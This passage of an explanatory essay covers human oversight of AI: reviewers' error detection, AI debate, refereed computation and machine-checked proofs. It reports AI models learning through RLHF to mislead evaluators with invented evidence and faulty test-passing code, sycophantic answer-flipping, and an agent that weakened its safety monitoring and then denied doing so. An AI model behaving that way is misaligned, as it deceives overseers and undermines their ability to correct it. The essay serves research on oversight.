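### How well people spot a wrong answer

When an AI indicates which answers it has low confidence in, people can concentrate on those cases, but they may not do much better on them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence, of which the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right. The gain on the questions it had got wrong was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and people adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not.

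An AI that has been reliable may be harder to doubt. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. Being right also gave human advisers a clearer advantage than AI ones. Trusting an adviser with a good record is reasonable, but it leaves people less prepared for the times when the adviser is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people judged a system they knew was right most of the time, and concludes that it is difficult to give people in that position useful help.

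Experts can also notice a problem and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They changed their own ratings in 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right, so the errors they noticed had little effect on their final ratings.

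Experts' reluctance to overrule an AI may be partly sensible. If an AI made errors in 100 of 1,000 ratings, experts with this record would catch 44 errors and wrongly object to 90 correct ratings. Only about a third of their objections would be right, so an expert who disagreed with the AI would have good reason to look again before overruling it. The same experts would be more useful if the AI made errors more often, or if missed errors did more harm than false alarms.

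### How training can reward errors that are hard to dispute

Many developers train language models partly on human approval, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers this program scores highly. The training therefore rewards answers people approve of, whether or not the answers are correct.

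Suppose reviewers approve 90% of correct answers, 20% of answers with an obvious error and 80% of answers with a subtle one. A model gives 100 answers, and training replaces its obvious errors with subtle ones.

| | Correct | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 20 | 74 | 20 of 40 |
| After training | 60 | 0 | 40 | 86 | 32 of 40 |

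Reviewers' approval rises by 12 points although the model is no more accurate. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the errors reviewers see and object to are removed, while the model is rewarded for the ones they miss. Similarly, an agency that corrects only disputed decisions leaves in place the errors that people could not or did not dispute.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real reviewers. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct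 judgments. They trained two models on the reading task, one using ratings collected for that task and the other using general ratings of chatbot answers.

| Task | Rise in approval after training | Evaluators' error rate | Rise in wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for the task | 6.0 points | From 42.9% to 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general ratings | 9.4 points | From 40.8% to 48.2% | 23.5 points |
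| Programming | 14.3 points | From 31.3% to 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. On the reading task, they learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, evaluators typically ran two or three simple tests, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed such tests and were harder to read.

Other researchers have since questioned whether ordinary training would have this effect. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the experiment cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The program that scored the answers did not see the stories at all, so training could reward little except a convincing argument.

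*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that with the full stories supplied and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the harmful effect disappeared. The critique's experiments repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the test with human evaluators. The critique also accepts that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The post includes a reply from Wen's team, which argues that real reviewers cannot check long documents in a few minutes either.

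The criticism weakens the study as evidence that normal training makes models misleading, but it has less bearing on how well the evaluators judged the answers. Even before the training, and with the story in front of them, they misjudged more than 40% of answers, compared with the 50% they would have misjudged by tossing a coin. Three minutes was too short to check the work, regardless of how the model had been trained.

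Developers now also use AI systems to grade answers, which can create a similar incentive. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) gives a user's impression, rather than a measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

### Asking the AI to check itself

The easiest way to object is to ask the AI whether it is sure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question "Are you sure?" changes 4 to 11% of answers, although it gives the model no new information. A model trained on approval may have learned to agree with people because agreement was rewarded. If it changes its answer whether or not it was wrong, the change is weak evidence of a mistake, and an overseer who wrongly objects may replace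 a right answer with a wrong one.

An AI's account of its own work can also be false. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during a routine task and then told the user that it had not. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. One incident can't establish how often such statements are false, but it shows why an overseer needs records that the agent did not write, just as the judges in the Post Office cases needed records that the Post Office had not selected.

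### When it makes sense not to check

Nobody can check everything, and often nobody should. If a share *q* of outputs is harmful, a reviewer spots a fraction *d* of those, and each one causes harm *H*, a check is worth its cost *c* only if

qdH > c

Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, a careful reader spots half of the harmful ones, and each one that runs takes ten hours to fix. Reading a command then saves 0.001 × 0.5 × 10 hours, or 18 seconds, on average. If reading a command takes 30 seconds, the user saves time by approving them all. If a harmful command destroyed data that took 1,000 hours to replace, each check would save half an hour on average.

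The approval rate alone cannot show whether people are overseeing an AI well. A programmer who skips reviewing small changes to tests but studies anything that touches customer data may approve nearly everything and still use their time sensibly. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves even when its automated check is on.

Deciding which outputs to check based on risk works only if the reviewer can tell in advance which ones are risky. The OpenAI agent weakened its monitoring during ordinary coding work, which a reviewer short of time might reasonably have left unchecked.

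## Using a second AI or checkable proof to make objections cheaper

Checking more of an AI's work would be worth an overseer's time if each check were faster or caught more errors. In the earlier example, reading a command took 30 seconds and saved only 18 on average, so it was not worth doing. Suppose a second AI pointed to the risky part of each command, and the user could then check it in 5 seconds and catch 80% of the harmful commands instead of half. Each check would then save about 29 seconds on average. Researchers have tried to get this kind of help from AI systems that argue against each other and from proofs that a computer can check.

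### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge:

1. Two systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors.

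"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems asked where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the passport will arrive in time, rather than compare everything about the two places.

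The debate method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, systems trained this way should learn to answer honestly, and users could accept their answers without a debate each time.

A debate can also settle questions that would take the judge far too long to work out alone. Suppose one system claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Its opponent asks for separate counts for 1–50 and 51–100. The true counts are 15 and 10, so if the system's two counts add up to 26, at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one and asks for that range to be split again. After at most seven splits, they disagree only about whether a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13, so the first system loses.

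Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the judge could settle only problems whose answers come with a quickly checkable proof.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two systems chose the pixels to support rival answers, the judge's accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The systems could not alter the pixels they revealed. Debate needs some evidence of this kind, because a judge cannot settle a dispute about how a coin landed without seeing the coin.

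### Halving a disagreement 20 times

Computer scientists had already used a similar idea to check long calculations. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) considered a client who pays for several powerful computers to run a program that the client's own machine is too weak to run. Their protocol lets the client find the right answer as long as at least one of the computers follows it.

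Suppose two computers run the same program for 1,048,576 steps and report different results. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe how a referee can settle the dispute:

1. The referee asks both for a fingerprint of the machine's complete state halfway through, after step 524,288. A fingerprint is a short code that in practice differs whenever the states differ.
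2. If the fingerprints match, the computers first disagree somewhere in the second half. If they differ, the disagreement starts in the first half.
3. The referee repeats the question for the middle of the disputed half, and so on. After 10 halvings, 1,024 steps remain in dispute, and after 20 only one does.
4. Both computers agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it. The referee carries out the step and sees who is wrong.

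If each step took the referee a minute, running the whole program would take about two years. With the halving method, the referee asks 20 questions and works for one minute. A program twice as long would need only one more question.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks. It finds the training step at which two providers diverged, then the single operation within that step. Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so two honest providers could appear to disagree. *Verde* prevents this by fixing the order, which made training and running a small language model about 60% slower. Even with a second provider repeating all the work, the total computation is less than ten times that of one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly would take at least 10,000 times as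 much.

If all the providers are dishonest, the referee still accepts a wrong result. The method also checks only whether a provider ran the program as specified, and a correctly run language model can still give a false answer.

### When neither side can find the faulty step

Arguments in ordinary language are harder to check this way. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers fixed several problems with evasive and ambiguous answers, but a dishonest debater could still often construct an argument so complicated that neither side could find its fatal error. The researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

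Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. If the judge has time to check only 10 steps chosen at random, there is a 99% chance of missing the error. The honest debater can only insist that there is an error somewhere. A dishonest debater could say the same about an argument with no errors, and the judge would have little basis for telling the two cases apart.

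Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A fast test shows that it is the product of smaller prime numbers without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors, which is far too hard. They don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is difficult. In the physics debates, they found no similar sign that would alert a judge.

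A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its errors are. The debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, then argues that it supports the answer. With enough claims, some are probably false, and together they can support almost any answer.

Refereed computation avoids the problem because an honest computer can reproduce the machine's state at every step, so it can always identify which half is wrong. An expert may know from experience that an answer is wrong but have no such record. Seema Misra's computer expert, who lacked Fujitsu's records, was in a similar position. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a related difficulty: an AI may reach an answer by a short route that people cannot follow, while the version they could judge is too long to write out.

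### Letting the doubt count against the argument

The 2018 theory assumed that an honest debater had unlimited computing power and could therefore find any error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the debater must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

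Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid this burden by giving the two systems different jobs:

1. The *prover* answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
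4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Here the prover has to find an error in the estimator's probabilities, whereas in earlier versions the opponent had to find the prover's error. If neither can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover loses when its argument is too tangled for anyone to check.

This rule can also reject a sound argument. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 claims are all true, and they are, but the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. If errors in the claims were independent, the chance that all 100 were true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover cannot do much about this, because each probability is only one point too low.

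Now suppose the conclusion needs any 60 of the 100 claims to be true. If each is 99% likely to be true, the expected number of false claims is one, and the chance that more than 40 are false is below 3% even if the errors are related. Small doubts about the claims then barely affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property *stability*.

The theorem shows that a prover with a correct and stable argument can always win if it can solve the smaller problems. It also shows that an honest estimator with comparable computation can win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. The method therefore rejects some good work when the argument is unstable, but it should still not reward bad work.

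The first version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it, and became co-authors on the July 2026 version.

The corrected theorem does not show which real questions have stable arguments, or that an AI could find them. It also assumes that the person can reliably judge the final small claim. The guarantee applies once both systems play well, and nobody has proved that ordinary training would teach them to. Because the guarantee holds on average over many questions, it could also allow a rare but disastrous mistake.

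### What experiments have found

In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested debates about a text that the judge could not read. Debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer, but the advantage shrank when the judge could see the text. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tried debate on mathematics, coding and logic as well, and found smaller gains. These summaries come from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which suggests that some of the early benefit came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

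Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the material from the start. A stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In debate, unlike in consultancy, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution before the judge decided. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The last column below shows how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1 score compared with consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

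| Task | Stronger model (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

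Debate had no measurable effect in the second and third rows. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge and the judge did check. With debate, those judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones. These differences may explain why debate helped only some pairs, but five pairs are too few to confirm this.

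The critic's first objection produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Overseers could therefore ask for one criticism of each answer and skip the rest of the debate.

A second AI used as a critic helps only if it detects the error. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and the critic catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. If 40 of the errors come from a misconception that the critic shares, it misses all 40 and catches 80% of the other 60, so 52 get through. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to share misconceptions, and their agreement could make the judge more confident in a wrong answer. A critic from another developer might help, but models trained on similar data can have the same gaps.

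Debate may help people more consistently than it helps weaker AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped them correct their judgments, but results for AI judges were mixed. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could have been due to chance.

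The weakest judges may do better if the two systems cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step and gave the judge the result. Cooperation beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but was worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. Stronger judges may learn from seeing the conflict. Cooperation also offers less protection, since neither system gains by exposing an error that both have an incentive to leave alone.

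A judge can respond to how a debater argues as well as to the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) kept the facts and conclusions of speeches fixed while letting the style of reasoning change, and concluded that cognitive biases undermine debate. If so, training could reward the more persuasive style, much as training on human approval can reward errors that reviewers miss.

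None of these experiments tested debate in the situation it is meant for, where the judge is far less capable than the debaters and nobody knows the right answer. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight game. With the same gap in ability between overseer and AI, debate succeeded more often than the other three, but all four succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

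### Proofs that a computer can check

Prover-estimator debate rejects fragile arguments, including most long mathematical proofs, in which one false step can ruin the conclusion. A *proof assistant* such as Lean or Rocq can handle these proofs because it checks every step against fixed logical rules. The program rejects any proof that contains a faulty step, so an objector doesn't have to find the step or persuade a judge, and nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

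Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) gives an idea of how much work a checkable proof can save reviewers. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In 2026 Claude took 11 days to write a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. That version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody needs to read those lines to trust the result, but somebody must confirm that the one-line statement at the top is Fermat's theorem, which is fairly easy.

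Software is a more useful test for oversight. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The properties came from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test tries only some possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them up to a set size. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way.

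EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply only to 239 specific ways into the libraries and to inputs under 64 MB. Within those limits, they show that the program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, which is narrower than showing that the software is safe. They also rely on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, which could differ from the real ones.

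A program can have all these properties and still do the wrong thing. A proof could have shown that Robodebt's software never crashed, and even that it divided each person's income evenly over the right number of fortnights, without revealing the fault, which was the decision to average. Trying to prove that each cash delivery appears in the accounts exactly once might have exposed a fault like the one in the Horizon example, but only if someone had thought to ask for that proof.

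Several specialists made this point in September 2026, after the head of Claude Code described finding bugs with formal methods. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains that people must specify a property before they can verify it, and that TLA+, a language for describing software designs, cannot express some properties. Even if the design is correct, the code may not follow it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and what to assume. They work for a company that sells verification, but their argument does not depend on that.

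A proof may also depend on an important assumption. Lean accepts some statements, called *axioms*, without proof. The Ethereum Foundation catalogued the assumptions behind published proofs for SP1, a system for showing that a program ran correctly. These assumptions included the consistency of the computer's memory and the correctness of certain lookup tables. If one of them were false, Lean would still accept the proofs that relied on it.

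When a machine has checked a proof, an overseer can skip the steps and review only the statement and its assumptions. For a theorem or a crash test, these can be short enough to read. Nobody knows how to state "this report is fair" or "this plan is in the customer's interest" precisely, so proofs cannot replace judgment there.

### Which redress designs carry over

Four of the ideas for correcting automated decisions could also help people oversee AI. Some already work in narrow technical settings.

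| Design | Nearest working example | Status for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of unchallenged outputs | Federal re-checks of insurance denials | Proposed as a routine; related experiments exist |
| Duty on the AI's side to produce evidence | Machine-checked proofs of software | Tested for narrow properties; proposed for most work |
| Work held back until objections are settled | Dispute periods on blockchains | In use for code and some calculations; proposed for most work |
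| Channel for affected third parties | Appeals against automated decisions | Only proposed |

*Audits* would estimate how many bad outputs overseers accept. Anthropic measured this once, in an experiment with planted dangerous commands. Elasky and colleagues propose checking, before anyone relies on a debate system, whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

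Random audits are worse at catching rare disasters than common mistakes. If one accepted output in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing none. Even if an auditor found no dangerous outputs in that sample, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%. The auditor would have to check far more outputs, or concentrate on those that involve access to money, personal data or the monitoring system.

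*A duty to produce evidence* would change the default so that an overseer rejects work unless it comes with checkable evidence. Prover-estimator debate applies this rule to arguments, but so far only a theorem supports it. An organisation would lose some good work that arrives without proof. The duty would also fail if the AI could meet it with evidence as hard to check as the original work.

*Holding work back* gives people time to object before any harm happens. Some blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, already do this for calculations too large to run on the ledger. One party posts a result, and others have a limited time to challenge it. If somebody does, the ledger settles the dispute using the halving method. If nobody does, the result stands, so the system is safe only if at least one honest party is watching. By contrast, a pull request on GitHub stays unmerged if nobody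 responds.

These systems also show how people can abuse a right to object. An attacker can invent many identities and post a false claim under each, so an honest party must refute them all. Some systems demand a deposit that liars forfeit, but this can exclude honest people who can't afford it. Nehab and Teixeira designed a tournament in which the number of rounds grows much more slowly than the number of false claims. Against 1,024 false claims, an honest party would need roughly 10 rounds instead of 1,024 disputes.

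The harm from waiting depends on the task. A day's delay matters little before an agency stops someone's benefit, but it could make an AI useless for responding to a cyberattack. An organisation could let an AI take reversible actions at once and delay those that are hard to undo, such as deleting records.

*A channel for third parties* would cover people who never see the AI or its overseer but are harmed if its work is wrong. Debate between two AI systems cannot replace this channel, because an HMRC file would not show them that a family had never boarded their flight. On a blockchain, anyone with a stake in a result can challenge it, but they can rerun the calculation themselves, which a benefit claimant cannot do with an agency's decision.

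A second AI might still make it easier for such people to object by identifying the one fact a decision depends on. HMRC could have asked that family whether they had boarded their flight, instead of sending a 73-question form.
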